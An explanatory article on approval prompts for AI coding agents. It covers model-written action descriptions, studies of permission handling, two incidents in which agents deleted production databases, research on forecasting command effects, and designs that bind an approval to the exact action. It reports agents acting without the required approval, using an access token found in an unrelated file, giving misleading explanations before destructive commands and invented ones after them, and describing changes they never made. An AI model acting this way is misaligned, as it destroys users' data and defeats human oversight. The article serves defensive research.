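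Microsoft's VS Code guide *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that a model can generate a convincing explanation that is wrong. For this reason, *Use tools with agents* instructs reviewers to expand the details of a tool call and check its inputs before they approve it. VS Code's security guidance likewise tells them to review the inputs and "not only the agent's explanation".

### When no prompt appears

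A description can't help a reviewer who never sees a prompt. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents: Codex, the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Only Codex is in the table above. In May and June 2026, they gave the agents access to a test email account or a local folder where the product allowed it, tested them on tasks under each available permission setting, and checked whether they followed the settings.

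The Claude chatbot sometimes created email drafts without asking, even when that action was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log contained a request marked `approvalRequired: false`. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. They concluded that a model was sometimes deciding whether approval was necessary without notifying the user, who could prevent this only by blocking the tool. When they asked Claude why it had done this, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. Claude composed that answer afterwards, so the log is better evidence.

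The other products differed. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without approval. Codex had a visible switch for automatic review, which was off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. In Claude Cowork, an old task kept its permission to delete files when the user reopened it, although a warning suggested otherwise.

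Michael and Roesner argue that frequent prompts can create the appearance of control while a model makes some of the decisions. They could only observe the products they studied from outside, and those products change quickly. They examined who approves an action and how openly, but did not compare the wording of the prompts. Their results still matter for how much any description can help, because a reviewer who sees only some requests may believe they are seeing all of them.

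### Four errors

The following examples are invented, except for the first description, which comes from Claude Code's tool definition.

A description can be true but omit an effect that matters to the reviewer's decision. For example, "Install package dependencies" accurately describes `npm install`, but it doesn't mention that the command can run scripts included in the code it downloads from other people. Every short description leaves something out, so an omission is an error only if the reviewer might have decided differently with the missing information.

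**Misstatement.** The description contradicts the action. An agent proposes this command and describes it as "Delete exports older than 30 days":

```
find exports -type f -mtime -30 -delete
```

The minus sign before the 30 selects files changed within the last 30 days, so the command would delete the recent exports and keep the old ones. A plus sign would make the command match the description. A reviewer who knows the `find` command can spot this error from the prompt alone.

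A description can match the action but rest on **a false belief about the state** of what the action affects. Suppose an agent proposes `DROP TABLE sessions_old;` and describes it as "Drop the unused sessions_old table". The statement does delete that table, but a billing report in another system reads the table every month. The agent missed this because it searched only the code in its own folder. A reviewer can't find the error by reading the statement, because the statement doesn't show whether the table is used.

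A model-written description can give the reason for an action without saying what the action does. For example, an agent might describe `rm -r ~/Videos` as "Free up disk space." This is true, but it would also describe a command that emptied the trash, so a reviewer who needs the space could approve the command without realizing that it deletes their videos.

One description can contain several of these errors. "Clean up temporary test data" gives a purpose, omits which data the agent would delete, and makes two claims about the state: that the data is temporary and that it is for testing. Words such as "unused", "duplicate", "old" and "staging" deserve particular attention because they often make an action seem safe, and often nothing in the command supports them.

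A model can make any of these four errors without intending to deceive, though it can also write a false description on purpose. How often each error occurs is an empirical question.

### Why the action and the description go wrong together

Sometimes a description exposes a mistake in the command. In the `find` example, the agent had the right plan but wrote the wrong sign. The description reflects the plan, so it doesn't match the command, and a reviewer who can read both may notice the mismatch. This works only for slips, where the plan is right but the command doesn't follow it.

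A false belief can affect both the model's action and its description of that action. The model produces both from the context c, so the action can be written a = h(c) and the description D = g(c). If the context leads the model to conclude wrongly that a database is a test copy, the model may propose to delete it and describe the deletion as "Delete the test database". The action and the description agree because both come from the same mistaken conclusion, but a reviewer might take their agreement as confirmation that the conclusion is correct.

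A small calculation shows how little the description adds in such a case. Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions of databases that it takes to be test copies, and 5 of them are really in production, meaning that customers depend on them. The agent writes "test database" all 100 times. A reviewer who knew only that 5 in 100 such proposals were wrong would face a 5 percent risk before reading the description, and the same 5 percent afterwards. In terms of probability, the description is equally likely whether the agent is right or wrong:

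P("test database" | test copy) = P("test database" | production) = 1

The evidence therefore does not change the odds. If the company's records were correct, software that looked up each database in them could separate the 5 from the 95.

Real descriptions vary more than this. A model may hedge when it is uncertain, or it may detect the problem while writing the description and withdraw the proposal. Asking for a description can therefore be useful even if nobody reads it, but only if the context contains some sign of the problem.

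Having the model write the description in a different context can weaken the connection. An experimental feature in Codex sent a command that needed approval to the model in a new conversation, so that the existing conversation wouldn't influence the answer. The model summarised the command, rated its risk as low, medium or high, and named a category such as data deletion. If the call failed or took longer than five seconds, the reviewer saw the ordinary approval prompt. A user can do much the same by hand by pasting the command into a separate chat, as the reply on Cursor's forum suggested.

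In a new conversation, the model can catch misstatements because it reads the command without knowing the command's intended purpose, so it can't describe that purpose instead of the effect. But it has no more access to the state than it had in the first conversation, and often has less. Given `DROP TABLE sessions_old;`, the model can warn that the statement permanently deletes a table, but it can't know about the billing report.

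Two incidents from 2026 show how this can happen in practice, although the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers courses in data engineering. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how Claude Code destroyed the community's course platform on 26 February 2026.

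Grigorev was using the agent and Terraform to move another website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the setup that already ran the course platform, but he had combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left Terraform's state file, its record of the resources that exist, on the old one. Without that file, Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources, asked the agent about it and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

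He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and it started deleting them with AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole production system.

The agent then wrote that it couldn't continue and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource in the state file. It added that since Terraform had created the resources, "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he didn't stop the agent. The command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and automated backups, and with them two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a copy and restored the database 24 hours after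 the deletion.

In the message, the agent gave a reason for choosing one deletion method over another but didn't specify which resources the command would delete. Grigorev took "them" to mean the duplicates, as the agent apparently did, but the state file now listed the production system. The agent's argument was sound for the duplicates, since Terraform had created them, but Terraform had also created the production system.

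The agent itself had replaced the state file, so the relevant information was in the session. A model can therefore be wrong about state it has read or even changed. It is unclear from Grigorev's account whether the model lost track of the replacement or never connected it to the command. Either way, the same mistake made `terraform destroy` look suitable and the explanation sound reasonable.

Terraform could have computed a preview with `terraform plan -destroy`, which uses the state file to list the resources that a destroy would delete. It would have listed only the duplicates if the state file had covered only those, but after the state file was replaced, it would have listed the course platform's database. The agent's message would have fitted either list. `terraform destroy` normally shows such a list and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command,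 and Terraform's auto-approve option skips the confirmation.

He would probably have understood the list. He teaches Terraform, as he says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and he had spotted the first problem from a list of resources earlier that evening. But he noticed that list only after Terraform had started work, so a preview would have needed to pause the command until he had read it. The preview might also not have made clear that the automated backups would be deleted with the database, which he hadn't expected.

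Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but deleting the production system also required the agent to swap the state files and Grigorev to accept its explanation. He no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands. He generates a plan, reviews it and runs the command himself.

### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

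The agent needed an access token for this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names, without knowing that it also gave permission to delete volumes. A single request deleted the production database in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation. Crane doesn't describe an approval prompt in Cursor or quote anything the agent wrote before the deletion, so there is no description to compare with the action. The request contained the operation `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`, which wouldn't have shown a reviewer whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

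A harness could have looked up the identifier before sending the request, provided that Railway's interface supplied the necessary details. The token had access to the entire interface, so permission would not have been an obstacle. The preview might have looked like this:

```
Delete volume 3d2c42fb-...
Environment: production
Used by: main database
Backups in this volume: also deleted
```

Crane proposes a warning that names the service using the volume. The last line would have required more work from the harness's developer. Railway documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but a preview that looked up only the environment and the service would have omitted this.

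After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent replied that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments. Crane presents this as a written confession. If it is accurate, the case is a clear example of a false belief about the state, and a description the agent wrote beforehand would probably have referred to a staging volume.

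But the confession is also model-written, and it has the same form as any description, D = g(c). By then the context included the loss of the database and a question from the company's founder. The model composed an explanation that fitted those facts rather than retrieving a record of its reasoning. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* gives a similar warning about details that came from the chatbot, and also reports that the data was eventually recovered.

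A complete log of the session could be used to check parts of the confession, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume. The log could confirm the guess about staging only if the agent had written something about it before the deletion. The agent may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to. In that case, it might have described the request as "Delete volume to fix credential mismatch", which gives a purpose but omits the environment.

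The confession can't show which of these a reviewer would have seen. Grigorev's case is better evidence for a shared cause, because he reports what the agent wrote before it ran the command. If a harness saves each description with its tool call before execution, investigators don't have to rely on what the model writes after it knows the outcome.

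## How accurate models are about the effects of actions

A description that a harness saves before an action runs is a forecast, because the model hasn't seen the result. The account Crane's agent gave after deleting the database was a report. A model may be good at one and poor at the other, because a model reporting on finished work may already have the result in its context, while a model making a forecast has to work out the result in advance. Approval prompts contain forecasts, so evidence about forecasting is more directly relevant to them than evidence about reporting.

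### Forecasting the result of a command

A language model can imitate a computer by reading a command and predicting its output. Researchers call a model used this way a language world model. They use these models to train agents, or to occupy attackers on a fake system, without running any commands. They have also developed several ways to score the accuracy of the predictions.

In *ShIOEnv*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) tested how accurately models predict both what a shell command prints and what it changes on the machine. They used 357 commands from the logs of honeypots, which are decoy computers that record what attackers type. They ran each command on a small virtual machine, recorded its output and changes, and then restored the machine.

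They used three scores. Exact match is the share of commands for which the whole prediction was right. Output similarity measures how close the predicted text was to the real text, from 0 to 1. Change overlap compares the set of predicted changes, P, with the set of real ones, R:

overlap = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|

The overlap between the changes a model names and the changes a command makes is the number in both sets divided by the number in either. If a command deletes four files and the model names three of them plus a file that survives, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

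| Method | Exact match | Output similarity | Change overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie, a honeypot program with hand-written rules | 16.5% | 0.345 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.1% | 0.582 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24.7% | 0.593 | 0.570 |
| CodeT5, a small model trained on 500,000 executed commands | 45.7% | 0.735 | 0.578 |

The two GPT models are small and old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the differences between the columns are more useful. The GPT models predicted printed output about equally well, but GPT-4o-mini was far worse at predicting changes. When Ragsdale and Boppana increased CodeT5's training data from 100,000 to 500,000 commands, exact match rose from 35.3 to 45.7 percent, while change overlap stayed at about 0.58. A model can therefore get better at predicting screen output without getting better at predicting file changes, which usually matter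 more to a reviewer.

A prediction scored as an exact match can still contain an important error. Ragsdale and Boppana replaced the numbers in each result with markers before scoring, so that a wrong process number or file size wouldn't count against an otherwise correct prediction. This makes sense for a honeypot, but under the same rule, a forecast of "20000 rows deleted" would match a real result of "1184 rows deleted".

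Newer models have scores on AgentWorldBench, a test that the Qwen Team introduced in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). It contains 2,170 moments from sessions in which agents used real software. The model under test sees the session so far and the agent's next action, then predicts how the software will respond. In the terminal part, it predicts the text on the screen after the agent types something. Another model, GPT-5.2, compares the prediction with the real screen and rates its format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality (whether it is complete without being too long). The final score is the average of the five ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

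Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, ran the terminal part with two current models. On its 354 records, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.76 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 60.65. The highest terminal score in *Qwen-AgentWorld* was similar, at 59.18 for Claude Opus 4.8. The separate ratings for GPT-5.6 Sol were:

| Format | Factuality | Consistency | Realism | Quality | Average |
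|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.2 | 41.7 | 65.2 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 55.76 |

Factuality, which covers details such as file contents and returned values, scored lowest. It was also the lowest score for DeepSeek, at 44.9. The predictions therefore tended to look like terminal output more than they matched the real output. The scores are ratings, so 41.7 doesn't mean that 41.7 percent of the facts were right.

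The scoring rules are also lenient about some facts that a reviewer would need. The prediction must match the output exactly if the output follows from the command and the session. But if the output depends on something already in the environment, such as installed software or files that the agent didn't create, a plausible guess is enough. This is fair to a simulator that has no access to the machine, but a reviewer may need to know how many files a folder already contains, or whether a database is in production, and a plausible but wrong guess about either could lead to serious harm.

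Predicting what a command prints is also different from predicting its effects. The command `rm report.txt` normally prints nothing, so a model can correctly predict an empty screen without knowing what was in the report or who still needed it. Long and colleagues use a similar example to explain why simulation is hard. The deletion may become visible only many turns later, when the agent tries to open the file.

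Trace2Env, a system from the same paper, gives the model records of earlier sessions in the same environment and tracks the state as the session continues. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's terminal score to 65.42 and its factuality to 50.5. In separate tests of its parts, recorded examples improved the score by 2.45 points, while general rules derived from the records made no clear difference without the examples. In a simulated portal for employee benefits, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.89 from the prompt alone and 98.11 with Trace2Env. So a low terminal score doesn't rule out good forecasts in a simpler environment, especially if the model has records of how that environment behaves. An agent that looks up the relevant facts before it writes a description should likewise do better than one that relies on general knowledge.

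### Plans that work only in the simulation

A forecast can also go wrong over several steps. To test this, researchers let an agent carry out a task in a language model's simulation, then replay its actions in the real environment. Long and colleagues did this with two text games: ALFWorld, which has household tasks, and SciWorld, which has science experiments.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the board game Diplomacy. Seven players write their orders in secret, and a program called the rules engine carries them out together. The agent succeeded if, after ten phases of play, it held at least as many supply centres as it started with. An older program that imitates human players chose the agent's orders, and GPT-6 Sol only predicted the resulting boards.

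| Simulated environment | Success in the simulation | Success of the same actions in the real environment | Success when the agent acts in the real environment from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 97% | 3% | 93% |
| SciWorld | 92.5% | 45% | 85% |
| Diplomacy, model given only the agent's orders | 83.6% | 39.8% | 65.0% |
| Diplomacy, model given all players' orders | 41.0% | 41.4% | 65.0% |

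In one ALFWorld session, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The real game would have ignored it, but the model predicted that the object was now in place. Its later predictions were consistent with that error, so the agent finished the task in a state the real game never reached. With Trace2Env, the agent succeeded slightly less often in the simulation (88 percent), but 85 percent of its attempts also worked in the real game. The 3 percent therefore reflects how this simulation worked, not a general limit on language models. The session still shows that a long, coherent forecast can depend on a single false assumption, as the agent's explanation to Grigorev did.

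The Diplomacy results point to a different cause. GPT-6 Sol's simulation greatly overestimated success when it had to guess the other players' orders. Once it received those orders, the success rates in the simulation and on replay were almost equal, although both were still well below 65 percent. What colleagues do while an approval request waits can make a forecast wrong in the same way, even though most colleagues aren't opponents.

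Choosing between options can make forecasts even more optimistic. In another Diplomacy experiment, Ni and colleagues let an agent compare up to 32 sets of orders and pick the one with the best forecast from a smaller model trained on the game. When that model didn't know the other players' orders, offering more options increased the predicted gain but not the real one. With more options, the agent was more likely to find one whose forecast was too optimistic. The same could happen with approval requests. A reviewer sees the action the agent preferred, and the agent may have preferred it because it underestimated the damage.

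Models can also predict differences that don't occur. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders in ways that left the real board the same, and GPT-6 Sol still predicted a different board in 40.4 percent of these cases. Random variation may explain some of these errors. In a related check, they repeated 17 groups of identical questions, and GPT-6 Sol predicted the same changes every time in only 3 of the groups.

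### Rare and costly side effects

Partial credit can make an uninformative forecast look good. When GPT-6 Sol knew only the agent's orders, it predicted the whole Diplomacy board correctly 7.5 percent of the time. Its F1 score, which credits each correctly placed piece and penalizes missed and wrongly added ones, was 83.3 percent. But a forecast that nothing would move scored 81.5 percent, because most pieces stay where they are. Almost any action also leaves most of a database unchanged, so a forecast that missed a deletion would still score close to perfect if it got credit for every unchanged row.

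Exact match avoids this problem, but it counts getting a word wrong in a status message and missing the loss of 9,730 orders as one failure each. The overall figure also depends mostly on ordinary cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 commands destroy something unexpected. A model that always forecasts the ordinary result, and gets the other 990 right, has an exact match of 99 percent even though it misses every case in which a warning would have helped.

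A better measure for approval is the miss rate:

miss rate = costly side effects missing from the forecast / all costly side effects

In this example it is 10/10, or 100 percent, and none of the scores above measures it. Those scores also come from fairly small tests. If 1 percent of AgentWorldBench's 354 terminal records involved a serious side effect, there would be only three or four cases, far too few for a reliable rate. A judge's rating also mixes factual accuracy with presentation, so good formatting can partly make up for leaving out a serious consequence.

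### Reporting on finished code

Evidence about how accurately models report their actions comes from pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, with a written description for the people who decide whether to accept it. Researchers can check whether the description matches the code.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

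s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part checks whether the length of the description suits the amount of code that changed. The file part checks whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, changed, and the task part checks whether its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests, or 1.7 percent, had one.

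The true rate is probably higher. Two of the researchers classified 600 of the pull requests by hand. In that sample, the score found only 54.8 percent of the clear mismatches, and 74.2 percent of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches. If the same rates held for the whole collection, there would be about 550 serious mismatches, or 2.4 percent. This is only a rough correction, because the 600 weren't a simple random sample. The score also doesn't check what the code does. A pull request described as sorting a list from newest to oldest could easily pass even if its code sorted the list from oldest to newest.

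The rates ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot, with Cursor at 4.5 percent. Claude Code's rate was 0.9 percent, but this was only 2 of 220 pull requests.

Gong and colleagues classified, by type of error, 432 pull requests whose descriptions they had judged partly or wholly wrong. Of those 432 descriptions, 45.4 percent claimed changes that weren't in the code, another 22.0 percent left out significant changes, and 18.8 percent contained generic or placeholder text.

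Some of the false claims may describe work that the agent planned but never finished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent writes the description before the code, it is predicting what it will do, even if a reviewer later reads the description as an account of what it did.

Other results are more favourable to the agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compares descriptions with code changes using CodeBERT, a model that turns text and code into lists of numbers whose similarity can be measured. The average similarity was 0.9356 for agents and 0.9285 for people. But this kind of score mainly measures whether a description and a change concern the same subject, so a high score is weak evidence that the description is true. "Fix the login check" would probably score well against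 a change that breaks the check. Gong and colleagues tried another model of this kind as a detector, and it flagged 60.0 percent of all pull requests, but only 8.3 percent of its flags in the hand-checked sample were correct.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits, the saved steps that make up a pull request, while people were better at summarising the whole. This is mildly encouraging for approval prompts, which usually concern one step. However, the study relied on similarity scores, and a commit message describes a change that already exists.

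Pull requests are an easier case than approval prompts in other ways too. The agent can reread the changed text before describing it, and checking whether a test file changed doesn't require knowing what is in a production database. But comparing a description with the code can't reveal every false report. For example, it may not reveal that an agent never ran the tests it said had passed.

### Measuring approval descriptions directly

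None of these studies measured the one-line descriptions in approval prompts, and their results can't be converted into an error rate for them. In AgentWorldBench, a model has to predict a whole screen of text, while a description only has to name the main effect, so a terminal score of 55.76 doesn't mean that 44 percent of descriptions would be wrong. A model can know that `npm test` runs the tests without being able to predict any of the output. It could also name the main effect correctly every time and still miss most of the side effects. The 1.7 percent for pull requests isn't a good estimate either, because a one-line description makes fewer claims that could be false but leaves out more.

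Researchers could measure these descriptions with an experiment like this:

1. They build test environments that they can copy completely, including files, databases and stand-ins for outside services that record emails and payments without sending them. Some contain hidden hazards, such as a rule that deletes linked records or a production database whose name suggests a test copy.
2. They give agents realistic tasks. Each time an agent proposes an action that needs approval, they save the tool call, the description and the model's context before anything runs.
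3. They run the action in a copy and list every difference between the state before and after. They also run any scheduled programs that would follow, so that delayed effects such as the deletion of old backups appear in the list.
4. People who haven't seen the description mark the effects that a reviewer would need to know about. Others then check which of these the description mentions and whether each of its claims is true.
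5. The same model receives the result and describes the action again. Comparing its two descriptions separates its ability to forecast from its ability to report.

Two scores would cover most of what can go wrong:

omission rate = important effects that the description leaves out / all important effects

misstatement rate = false claims / all claims

The customer deletion has two important effects, the loss of 1,184 customers and the loss of 9,730 orders. The description "Remove inactive customer accounts" mentions only the customers, so its omission rate is 1/2. If the raters accept "inactive" as accurate, its misstatement rate is zero. They would need a rule for whether a description that mentions the customers must also say how many there are. They would also have to compare the action with the employee's request, because neither score would show that the statement misses 312 accounts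 that have never logged in.

The saved context would help explain the errors. If it contained the rule about orders, the model had the information and failed to use it. If not, the agent never looked up the rule, and a better-written description couldn't have solved the problem. Researchers could also show raters the tool call alone and ask which effects they can identify. The difference would indicate how much the description adds.

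The experiment would need many cases with harmful side effects. If descriptions include the side effect in all of *n* independent cases, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true omission rate for such cases is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 cases with no omissions. If only 1 in 200 ordinary actions had a harmful side effect, researchers would have to collect about 60,000 actions to find 300 cases. The test environments should therefore contain planted hazards, with separate results for hazardous and ordinary actions. Researchers would also need logs of real work to estimate how common each hazard is, and so how often a reviewer would see a bad description in practice. Planted hazards include only those that someone thought of, so a low omission rate might not extend to hazards that nobody expected.

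## Making the approved action the one that runs

Even if a preview reports every effect of an action correctly, the harness may run a different action from the one it displayed, or run the same action after the state has changed, so its effects may differ from those the reviewer approved. Binding is a guarantee that only the action shown to the reviewer can run under that approval. Designers of digital signatures and payment systems had to solve this problem long before AI agents existed, and recent proposals for agents borrow from their work.

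### What you see is what you sign

Software signs a file digitally by combining it with the signer's secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signer's key signed exactly that file. But a person signing an electronic contract sees a page on a screen rather than the file's bits, and the same file may look different on another screen or another day. The principle "what you see is what you sign" requires the content on the screen to match the content being signed.

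Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, found that common office software often broke this principle. In one scenario, an employee sends an expense form to a manager, who signs it and passes it to the payments office. If the form displays small amounts to the manager and large ones to the payments office, that office sees a large claim with a valid signature. Kain and colleagues made test documents in Word, Excel, PDF and HTML email whose content depended on something outside the signed file, such as the date. Several signing products still accepted the signatures, although others resisted most of the tests. The work stopped their university from introducing a flawed system.

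An agent's command can have the same weakness. Suppose a reviewer approves `python3 deploy.py`, and another program edits `deploy.py` before the command runs. The same command now has a different effect. To prevent this, a harness must bind the approval to the script's contents as well as its name, and to any other file or setting that determines what the command does. Kain and colleagues mention a similar idea, signing every outside influence on a document, but note that it may not be feasible. They also suggest document formats that contain nothing changeable. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a command with its values already filled in, which leaves less to be decided after approval.

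Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the principle is literally false, because a signer only ever sees one possible representation of the bits. They propose a more exact requirement:

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

Here *F_S* is everything the signer's software does to turn the document into a display, *F_V* is the same for the software of someone who checks the signature later, and ≡ means that the two displays have the same meaning. This equivalence must hold for every later check on any computer. The displays don't have to be identical. For example, an order sent by fax is still valid if the copy is blurred, as long as the recipient can read it completely and without ambiguity.

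A machine executes an agent's action, and nobody has to read it again, so the test is whether what the display means to the reviewer matches what the machine does. A colored diff and a plain list of changed lines could both pass, but a vague sentence that fits several different actions could not.

### Displays that other software can't alter

In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) consider the computer itself the main difficulty. They regard signing on a general-purpose computer as untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely hard to establish that nobody has tampered with it. Their method for guaranteeing that the document signed matches the one displayed works directly only on plain ASCII text (basic letters, digits and symbols). More elaborate formatting would require someone to define a special layout language first.

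A hardware wallet, a small device that stores the secret key to a cryptocurrency account, avoids relying on the computer's screen. The computer prepares a transaction and sends it to the device, which displays the details on its own screen and signs only after the owner confirms. According to *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026), the details travel directly from a secure chip to this screen, bypassing software that someone could have altered. If malicious software on the computer changed the recipient, the device would display the changed recipient, but the owner would still have to notice the change.

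Coding agents usually have no such separation. The agent's messages and the approval prompt appear in the same terminal or editor window.

### Payments tied to an amount and a payee

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) applies a similar principle to electronic payments. When a customer pays remotely, the bank or other payment provider must normally tell the customer the amount and the payee. The customer's approval produces an authentication code specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, and the provider may accept it only once. A code for paying €50 to a bookshop therefore can't authorise €500 to the bookshop or €50 to anyone else. The Commission calls this dynamic linking and justifies it by the higher risk of fraud in remote payments.

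The provider must also protect the information on the customer's screen from alteration. If the customer uses a multipurpose device such as a phone, these protections must include a secure environment separate from the rest of the device. The regulation doesn't prescribe how to produce the code, which could involve a one-time password or a digital signature.

Binding, like a preview, covers only the facts that someone chose to include. For a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the named payees. Moving €1,000 from one of those payees to another changes neither, so the wording wouldn't require a new approval.

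Showing a payee's name also helps only if the account belongs to that payee. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), new EU payment rules would extend existing checks that a payee's name matches the account number. The Council of the EU adopted its position on these rules in October 2026, and the European Parliament still had to adopt them.

Payment providers may skip this procedure for small remote payments, within limits on their total or number, and for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. They may also skip it for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, although adding someone to the list requires full authentication. Coding agents have similar shortcuts, but these can be much broader. For example, a Claude Code user can approve a command and every later one that begins the same way, before the agent has written the later ones.

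### Consent Integrity

A compromised agent can deliberately misdescribe its action to the reviewer. Weng proposes a property called Consent Integrity that an approval system should have even when the agent is compromised. It adapts the idea behind signatures and hardware wallets, but agents add two complications. With a wallet, the untrusted part is the computer that prepares the transaction, whereas an untrusted agent may also write the reviewer's summary. A wallet's transaction is also easy to interpret once decoded, but an agent's action may reach the operating system as a request to start a program or write a file, which software must translate into something a person can judge.

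An approval system has Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

1. **Truthful rendering.** A trusted program outside the agent, called the mediator, works out what to display from the action itself and not from the agent's description.
2. **Faithfulness.** The display includes the facts that matter for security. These are network connections and their destinations, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, gaining extra privileges and writing outside the trusted workspace. It must include them even if the action hides them in encoded text.
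3. **Trusted path.** The prompt and the answer travel through a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer for the reviewer.
4. **Bind-to-execution.** No other action can run under the approval.

The second condition covers the kinds of danger an action poses, not their size. For the customer deletion, a display could meet it by showing that the statement permanently destroys data, without mentioning the 9,730 orders. To show the size, a harness would also need a preview that counts the affected rows.

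#### What an analyser can decode

No software can fully decode every action. Weng gives the example of a compiled program whose contents the analyser can't interpret. He therefore adds a version of Consent Integrity that is defined relative to a particular analyser, *D*. The other three conditions stay the same, but the display only has to include the security-relevant facts that *D* can reliably extract. If *D* can't classify an action, the mediator must label it uninspectable or high-risk.

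The goal is to have no silent approval bypasses. A silent approval bypass occurs when a security-relevant action runs after approval and the mediator neither displayed the relevant fact nor warned that it couldn't inspect the action. This definition handles the ambiguity of empty previews well. But a useless analyser could meet the goal by labelling every action uninspectable, so an evaluation needs to measure both how often the analyser can explain an action and how often it misses a danger.

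#### From the intercepted action to the hash check

In Weng's design, an action passes through the following steps:

1. The agent requests an action, and the mediator intercepts it before anything runs.
2. The analyser puts the action into a standard form and decodes any hidden parts. If the action runs a local script, the analyser reads the script too. It also keeps a record of where files came from, so it can recognise a program that the agent downloaded earlier.
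3. The analyser lists the dangers it finds or labels the action uninspectable. If it does neither, the action runs without a prompt.
4. Otherwise, the mediator displays its findings. It may also include the agent's description, clearly labelled as untrusted.
5. If the reviewer approves, the mediator ties the approval to a hash of the exact action. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some content, and in practice any change to the content produces a different one.
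6. When an action arrives for execution, the mediator computes its hash and compares it with the approved one. If they differ, it refuses to run the action.

Changing the cutoff date in the customer deletion from 2024 to 2025 after approval would change the hash, so the mediator would block the new statement. For a command that runs a script, the hash would also have to cover the script's contents to prevent the `deploy.py` problem.

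Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines of Python. It includes the analyser, the display and the hash check, but not the protected channel for prompts and answers or the interception that would force every action through the mediator. Weng specifies both and assumes that they work. These are large assumptions, because a hash check can't stop an action that reaches the operating system by another route, and an agent that can answer the prompt itself doesn't need to change the action.

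#### Results on two collections of commands

Weng tested the analyser on commands from two catalogues that other people had compiled. He produced 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a community list of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The other catalogue, tldr-pages, covers normal usage and supplied 28,798 commands for 6,503 tools.

| Result | Documented abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
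| Prompt that names a danger | 30.5% | About 8.9% |
| Prompt with the label "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90.0 percent of the abuses (the first two rows combined) and let the other 10.0 percent, or 133 commands, pass silently. Eight of those 133 were basic operations that are harmless by themselves.

The 90 percent figure overstates how useful the prototype would be in practice. For about two thirds of the abuses it flagged, the prototype could only warn that it couldn't inspect the command. It gave the same warning for 87.0 percent of ordinary commands, a higher rate than for abuses, so the warning would give a reviewer no new reason to suspect misuse. A prompt that named a danger was more informative because it was about three times as common among abuses as among ordinary commands.

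The 87 percent figure doesn't predict how often a developer would see the warning, either. tldr-pages gives examples for thousands of tools, many of them obscure, and a tool that someone uses every day counts no more than one they never use. If most of an agent's commands involved a few familiar tools that the analyser trusted, the warning could appear much less often.

#### The list of trusted tools

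The mediator has a list of tools whose commands can run without a prompt if the analyser finds nothing wrong. All 133 silent passes involved tools on this list. Of the ordinary commands, 83.4 percent received the "uninspectable" label only because their tool wasn't on the list.

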